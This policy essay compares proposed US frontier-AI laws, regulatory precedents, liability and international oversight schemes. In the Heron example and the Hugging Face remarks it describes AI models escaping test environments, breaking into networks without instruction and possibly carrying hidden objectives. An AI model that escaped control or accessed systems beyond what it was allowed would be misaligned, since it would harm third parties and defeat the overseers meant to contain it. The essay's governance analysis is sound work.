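SAFE goes furthest on recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI make a company set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors describe civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release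 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A much stricter proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that companies would also have to suspend advanced AI work until a new federal department had set safety requirements. A much weaker draft, which Anthropic circulated privately in the autumn, would let the Commerce Department stop a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

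### One model under three bills

Suppose each bill is in force and a company with $20 billion in revenue decides to train a model called Heron. This example assumes that the revised FRONTIER Act keeps July's size categories and emergency powers.

Under SAFE, CAISI could already have limited the computing power used for Heron, or required people to supervise research done by the company's AI agents. Under FRONTIER, the company would disclose how it uses AI to build AI, and auditors would check the disclosure. MONITOR would require a licence for release, so the company could start training without one.

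Before releasing Heron, the company wants its engineers to use it to write code. A licence required only for release would not cover this internal use. SAFE would require a government test first. Under FRONTIER, an IVO would judge whether the company's framework adequately covers internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend that use in an emergency. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on LessWrong, confirms that the July bill's emergency orders extended to models inside the company.

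Suppose Heron escapes from its test environment in one run out of 200, and experts disagree about how dangerous this is. Under MONITOR, Heron stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied. Under FRONTIER, the company can release it unless the government finds a danger serious enough to stop it. The July bill required an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and one escape in a test might not qualify. Under SAFE, the result depends on the standard CAISI has written for escapes.

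Most frontier models will produce ambiguous results like Heron's, so the bills differ most in who bears the burden of proof, which is the company under MONITOR and the government under FRONTIER. If Heron is released and later breaks into a supplier's network without being instructed to, SAFE gives the supplier a claim against the developer.

### SAFE's 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months later. At one doubling every four and a half months, that is

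2^(18/4.5) = 2^4 = 16.

A 12-hour time horizon would grow to 192 hours, or almost five working weeks. CAISI would therefore be writing standards for models much more capable than any it could test while drafting.

If the president signed SAFE at the end of June 2027, most of its duties would start 73 months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 32 months for the EU's. If he signed it after 20 July 2027, they would start under his successor, who might not want to enforce them.

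CAISI needs some time to hire evaluators and write standards, and Illinois allowed 18 months before its frameworks and audits become mandatory. But the largest developers already publish frameworks and report incidents under California law, so SAFE could start those duties within weeks and delay only the new tests. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, about 1.3 doublings, though agencies often miss such deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

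An early emergency power is useful only if officials can recognise an emergency. During the 18 months, they would rely on voluntary tests and the companies' own reports, much as they did when they withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June.

### How drugs, aircraft and reactors get approval

MONITOR would make frontier AI one of the industries whose products need federal approval, but those approvals work in quite different ways.

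A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for human trials, which can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new compound within ten months of accepting it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, then each aircraft. Certifying a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years. Manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. A company that modifies an approved design can seek approval for only the changes.

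A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a nuclear power plant. NRC engineers review the site and the design, and the commission holds a hearing. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two new reactors in 2008, received a licence in 2012 and opened the first in 2023. The NRC also stations inspectors at every operating plant, which makes it the closest model for SAFE's government evaluators.

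| Law | What led to it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1938: drug makers must submit evidence of safety before sale | Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, kills more than 100 Americans in 1937 | 8 months |
| 1962: the FDA must approve each new drug as safe and effective | Doctors link thalidomide to severe birth defects in 1961 | 11 months |
| 1926: federal approval of aircraft and pilots | Frequent crashes, and companies that wanted the public to trust flying | 22 years after the first powered flight |
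| 1958: one agency for aviation safety | Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people | 26 months |
| 1946: government monopoly on nuclear technology | The atomic bombs of 1945 | 12 months |
| 1954: licences for private reactors | The government opens nuclear power to companies | 3 years before the first large American plant |

The eight months in the first row understate how long the law took, because Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933. The poisonings led Congress to pass a bill that already existed. So the bills of 2026 could matter even if they fail, since Congress would probably turn to them after an AI disaster. Congress can also act before an industry has its first accident, as it did with nuclear licensing, although people already knew in 1946 that nuclear technology was dangerous.

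Under the 1938 law, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, a weakness that an AI law could repeat. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer responsible for thalidomide, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, which restarted the clock each time. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same weakness in a framework under which CAISI would test every frontier model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such a rule depends on the regulator having enough staff or a reviewer as persistent as Kelsey.

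### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug regulators have a settled method of comparing patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, for one disease and one dose. A frontier model has no single use and no equivalent of a standard dose, and criminals will search for requests that get past its safeguards. There is also no agreed test for whether a model has a hidden objective. A licensing agency would therefore have to approve models on weaker evidence than the FDA accepts, or approve very few.

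Developers also change their products much more often. If every update needed a ten-month review, time horizons would grow almost fivefold while the agency reviewed one application. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will be tested. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates, but the unexpected improvements that worry people most would be hard to describe in advance.

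The most serious difference is that a model, unlike an unapproved drug in storage, can do damage before anyone sells it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in a test. Nuclear regulation fits this problem better than drug regulation because it requires a licence before construction. SAFE's tests before internal use are a step in that direction. Amodei's outline of 30 November goes a little further by proposing risk assessments before training. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

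Licensing is still an option. The argument for it is strongest for the few models that could cause irreparable harm and weakest for ordinary updates to familiar products, which would soon create a backlog if a regulator treated them the same way.

### Constitutional limits

Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers companies that sell AI across the country. The First Amendment is a harder problem for a licensing law, because American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. Two federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected speech. The first, in 1999, ruled against requiring a licence to export encryption code, though the full court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

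A company that publishes a model's weights could argue that a licensing requirement is censorship. The government would reply that it is regulating what the software does, and in 2001 an appeals court accepted a similar argument about code for copying DVDs. The government's case would be stronger for a model that runs only on the company's servers, and for required tests of a model's hacking ability. It would be much weaker if the regulator judged a model's political opinions, as Chinese officials do. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly and go to court to justify a ban. Strict deadlines and prompt court review would help an AI law survive a similar challenge.

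SAFE's government evaluators raise a Fourth Amendment question, because officials normally need a warrant to inspect private business premises. There is an exception for closely regulated industries, but the Supreme Court has applied it to only a few, including mining and firearms dealing. Courts also expect Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a major economic question. SAFE's explicit wording on capability growth should help meet that requirement, and is legally safer than leaving CAISI to infer the power from a general duty to protect the public.

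### Existing agencies, courts and rules for companies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long argued for relying on existing agencies and laws instead of creating an AI regulator. The FDA already reviews medical AI, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that lies about its safety practices. These agencies can act today and understand their industries better than a new office would. They are also harder to capture, since a developer would have to win over a dozen of them. But no existing agency is responsible for a general-purpose model that escapes from a test or helps someone design a pathogen. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would fill part of this gap by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for catastrophic risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

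Courts could hold developers liable for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. No agency would have to predict which models are dangerous. Plaintiffs can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which METR and Redwood could not do after the Hugging Face breach. Judges and juries rarely build careers in the industry, so the industry is unlikely to capture them. But a lawsuit can take years, and it starts only after someone has been harmed.

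Liability also loses force when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. If a disaster would cost L and happens with probability p, and the company is worth V, the most it can expect to pay is

p × min(L, V).

If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company expects to pay at most $10 billion, so it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent it. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes the same point about harms that money can't repair, and concludes that only rules imposed before the harm occurs will work.

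To reduce this problem, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a natural test case. SAFE's liability rule would make such a case easier to bring, but the jury would still have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe.

In 2025 Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for rules that apply to a developer as a whole instead of to each model. A supervisor would examine a company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions, much as bank supervisors examine banks. The rules would still apply when the company updated a model, and would also cover models it never released.

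Deciding which companies to cover is difficult. The highest category in the July FRONTIER Act required both large revenue and large spending, so, like SB 53, it left out well-funded start-ups with few sales. Anthropic's draft would narrow that gap by covering companies with either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Neither threshold would cover a small team that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Supervisors would also need to know each company broadly, which takes longer than learning to run a single test.

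The most ambitious proposal is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is so far only a framework. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress itself to approve its charter, and every charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework also requires a union representative on the board and bars companies from owning both AI models and the infrastructure they run on. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". Congressional votes on individual companies would also be slow, and would give each company a strong reason to donate to members' campaigns.

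### Regulatory capture

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. This creates a risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Congress made a similar choice in 1954, when it had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress separated the two roles 20 years later, partly because critics thought the commission neglected safety.

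Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on a company's own staff. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. SAFE avoids this weakness because government employees would do the testing. They could still become too friendly with the people they work beside, so CAISI should move them to new sites after several years, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors.

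FRONTIER and MONITOR would depend on the small pool of private evaluators. If only three firms qualify, the regulator can't easily withdraw a licence from one of them. The July FRONTIER Act at least required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to examine the market's capacity and independence every year.

Companies can also influence the law. Transformer's editor argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) that Anthropic's draft reads as if its business interests had won, and that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. His argument has some merit, since the draft would have blocked June's directive against Fable 5 unless a judge agreed, and it bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty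 reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Court review is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, but the high threshold is much harder to defend on safety grounds because officials would have to predict mass casualties before they could act.

Political control is a separate danger. The president can fire a Commerce Secretary who has the power to block models, so he could direct its use against a company he disliked or prevent its use against one he favoured. Requiring written reasons and allowing quick appeals would limit unfair blocking. Only someone outside the department, such as a state with its own law, can do much about favouritism.

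### What voters want

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The result reveals little about voters' views on frontier regulation because it combines AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills or construction near their homes. Voters can also care strongly about AI and still oppose a federal regulator.

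Transformer's own poll on the 2028 election is more relevant. According to Hashim and colleagues, it found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Congress still can't tell from this result whether voters prefer licensing, liability or a longer wait before release, and few people have had reason to compare the three.

### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, which means winning over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would then need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

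Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". But he signed an accord that mentions future legislation, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* says Democrats might get help from sceptical Republicans. One such Republican, Maloy, already supports SAFE and emphasises that it "leaves room for Utah". A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties.

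State law is the obvious bargaining point. Republicans who want a single national rulebook have little reason to support a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place. Many Democrats, and the coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), insist that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised the earlier plan to displace state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the industry representative on the panel, said the real aim was a harmonised national approach, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A bill could achieve most of that without banning state laws if its standards were strong enough that states saw no need to add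 to them.

Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should lead on AI. The July FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena reports that the sponsors split its predecessor into 11 bills because it could have gone to as many as eight committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

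A select committee could gather expertise and question companies about risks that cross committee jurisdictions. But select committees often can't send bills to the floor, so the standing committees would still have to approve the text. Cantwell already has a framework, and she could again chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the power to advance it. Giving the main bill to that committee and Energy and Commerce, with short deadlines for the other committees, would probably be faster than setting up a select committee.

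## Proposals for an international regulator

A law passed in Washington doesn't bind a developer that trains and sells its models only in China. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, argue that national rules can't be enough, because models and the harm they do cross borders. People in one country can use a model developed in another, download its weights or steal them. Someone could use a model to design a pathogen in one country and release the pathogen in another.

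A country that slows down alone may also lose its lead. If the American lead were still four months, as it was when DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1, a six-month American pause would let China overtake. In the race model, a mild safety rule that binds only the leader can raise the risk of disaster. The argument is weaker for rules that barely slow developers down, such as incident reporting, which a country can require without waiting for others.

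There are three main designs for an international regulator. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries. Belfield (2024) proposes the other two in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

| Design | What it would measure | Who would check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Whether large training runs and data centres meet agreed standards | The agency itself | Weak alone, but loss of chips if a treaty backs it |
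| Chip treaty | Who holds advanced chips, and whether their country has approved rules for frontier AI | A chip registry and auditors, with the agency certifying the rules | No imports of advanced chips |
| Certification of countries | Whether a country's laws and regulator meet a common standard | An international body checks countries, and countries check companies | Other members ban products made with the country's AI |

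### Inspecting training runs

Belfield models his agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Like the IAEA, it would both police the technology and share its benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. It would grow out of the network of government testing institutes. If the institutes agreed on the best test for a particular danger and their governments all required it, that test would already be an international standard.

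The agency's checks would become more intrusive over time. It would first compare what companies had promised with what they published and what independent testers found. Later it could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would not show the auditor the content of the chips' work. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Eventually inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips for tampering.

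The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so much hardware. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and training achieves 40% of that, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. A secret cluster of 1,000 would need almost eight years. But just over 1,000 such chips could train the base model for DeepSeek's R1 in 90 days. Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to miss an efficient model than a huge one. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for his proposals.

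An agency modeled on the IAEA would have little power to punish violations. The IAEA refers them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. These two countries have most of the frontier developers, and they could block sanctions against themselves.

### Trading chips for oversight

Belfield would support the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Under the chip agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique ID in a registry. In later stages, the agreement would add tracing of chips between owners, random audits and monitoring features built into the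 hardware.

Controlling chips may be easier than controlling nuclear equipment. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Current American export controls restrict which chips China can buy regardless of its safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A treaty would let China buy better chips if it accepted inspections. China would therefore have a good reason to sign, but the United States would have an equally good reason to refuse because it would be giving up part of its lead.

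The offer also loses value as China learns to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build a domestic supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time for such a bargain, but that time is limited.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would leave companies to their national regulators. Their International AI Organization would examine whether each country's rules meet a common standard and whether the country enforces them. International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already work in a similar way. As one possible standard, a country would have to license:

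- models above a set amount of training computation, such as 10^24 operations
- companies that train models above a set size
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies

Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries. They might also have to write these bans into their own laws to stay certified. Normally, countries have to agree to punish an offender, and each would prefer the others to bear the cost. Here punishment would be the default, and countries would have to cooperate to prevent it. However, if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

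An import ban would be hard to apply to software. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and anyone can download an open-weight model without going through customs. The example thresholds also leave a gap. With the same chips as before, a data centre just below the 1,000-chip limit could train a model of 10^24 operations in about a month. The model would need a licence, but the data centre would not have to report it.

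The precedents are encouraging but limited evidence. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

### How long nuclear inspection took

| Date | Step | Years after the first plan |
|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy, with inspections. The Soviet Union opposes the plan | 0 |
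| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency | 7.5 |
| July 1957 | The IAEA's statute takes effect | 11 |
| 1961 | The IAEA adopts its first inspection rules, for small reactors | 15 |
| 1970 | The NPT takes effect | 24 |
| 1997 | The IAEA approves stronger inspection powers | 51 |

The 1997 reform followed the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while it was an NPT member under inspection. A working inspection system can therefore miss the kind of programme it was set up to find.

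In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. AI still had no such agency in December 2026, about 43 months later. The IAEA's statute had taken about the same time to follow Eisenhower's speech, and the agency needed another three and a half years to adopt its first inspection rules. At a rate of one doubling every four and a half months, there would be more than nine doublings in those three and a half years.

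Some critics reject the nuclear comparison because AI is software. Belfield replies that training needs enormous amounts of physical equipment and energy, which is true of the largest models. But the comparison fails once training is over, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original and send the copy to another continent within hours. A regulator would have to act before or during training, or ensure that nobody could steal the trained model.

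The political differences between nuclear and AI regulation are even greater. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without them. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, which have the most secrets to protect.

### Summits and UN bodies

Governments have so far created forums for discussion and some shared research. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised safety frameworks, and governments said they would try to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. The declaration from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025,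 contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain didn't sign it. A fourth summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026.

None of these declarations is binding, but the summits led to the network of testing institutes and to the scientific reports by Bengio and colleagues, which give governments some common evidence. Trager and colleagues hoped that a summit would start a six-month process to agree on the structure of an international regulator. Three years after Bletchley, no such agreement exists.

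In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules, and both are limited to non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. That September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council, which can impose binding measures but has not done so on frontier AI.

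### The United States and China

The US government has resisted both slowing AI down and creating a world regulator. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

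China's government is more supportive of a world body in its official texts. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 the government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The government did not offer in either proposal to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers, so it is partly an argument against American chip controls.

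The two governments nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

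The next exchange was due by November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

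The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", a clear change from his position in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would take place. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither announcement ends the governance lag by Liu's test.

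The US and China continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

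### Objections and smaller agreements

Many of the tools for verifying an AI treaty are still untested proposals. Even a perfect count of chips would show only how much computing power a country has. To judge whether a model was dangerous, inspectors would need the same imperfect tests as everyone else. Belfield replies that an agency can begin with simple checks and improve them, as the IAEA did. That works if the early checks cover something useful, such as the location of the largest data centres.

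Governments also fear that inspectors would pass secrets to rivals. Trager and colleagues answer that national regulators can inspect companies themselves, so the international body never needs to. But then the United States would have to trust what Chinese regulators said about Chinese companies, and vice versa. The IAEA faced a similar problem when governments began sharing intelligence with it after the discovery in Iraq. It let only a few employees see the intelligence and made them sign confidentiality agreements. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help, but think leading countries would still withhold some information.

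An international regulator might be slow, or might serve its most powerful members. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI. This rule would keep the leading countries involved but also give the most influence to governments that want their own companies to win. They also suggest an independent non-profit organisation, like ICANN, which manages internet domain names. Such an organisation could start without a treaty, but it would still depend on governments to enforce its standards.

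A group of allies could agree faster, because its members already share sensitive information. Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in one secure project. This could reduce competition among Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers and need only two governments to sign. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that September's modest results are close to the limit of what the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argues that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

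The incident channel is the easiest part to finish. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and it was working ten weeks later, without any need for inspectors. An AI channel needs more preparation because companies usually learn of an incident before governments do. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. The United States has no such federal rule, and the Medicare case shows how late a foreign government can hear of an incident.

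Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a notice. Such a rule would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because the affected country would have some of the evidence in its own logs.
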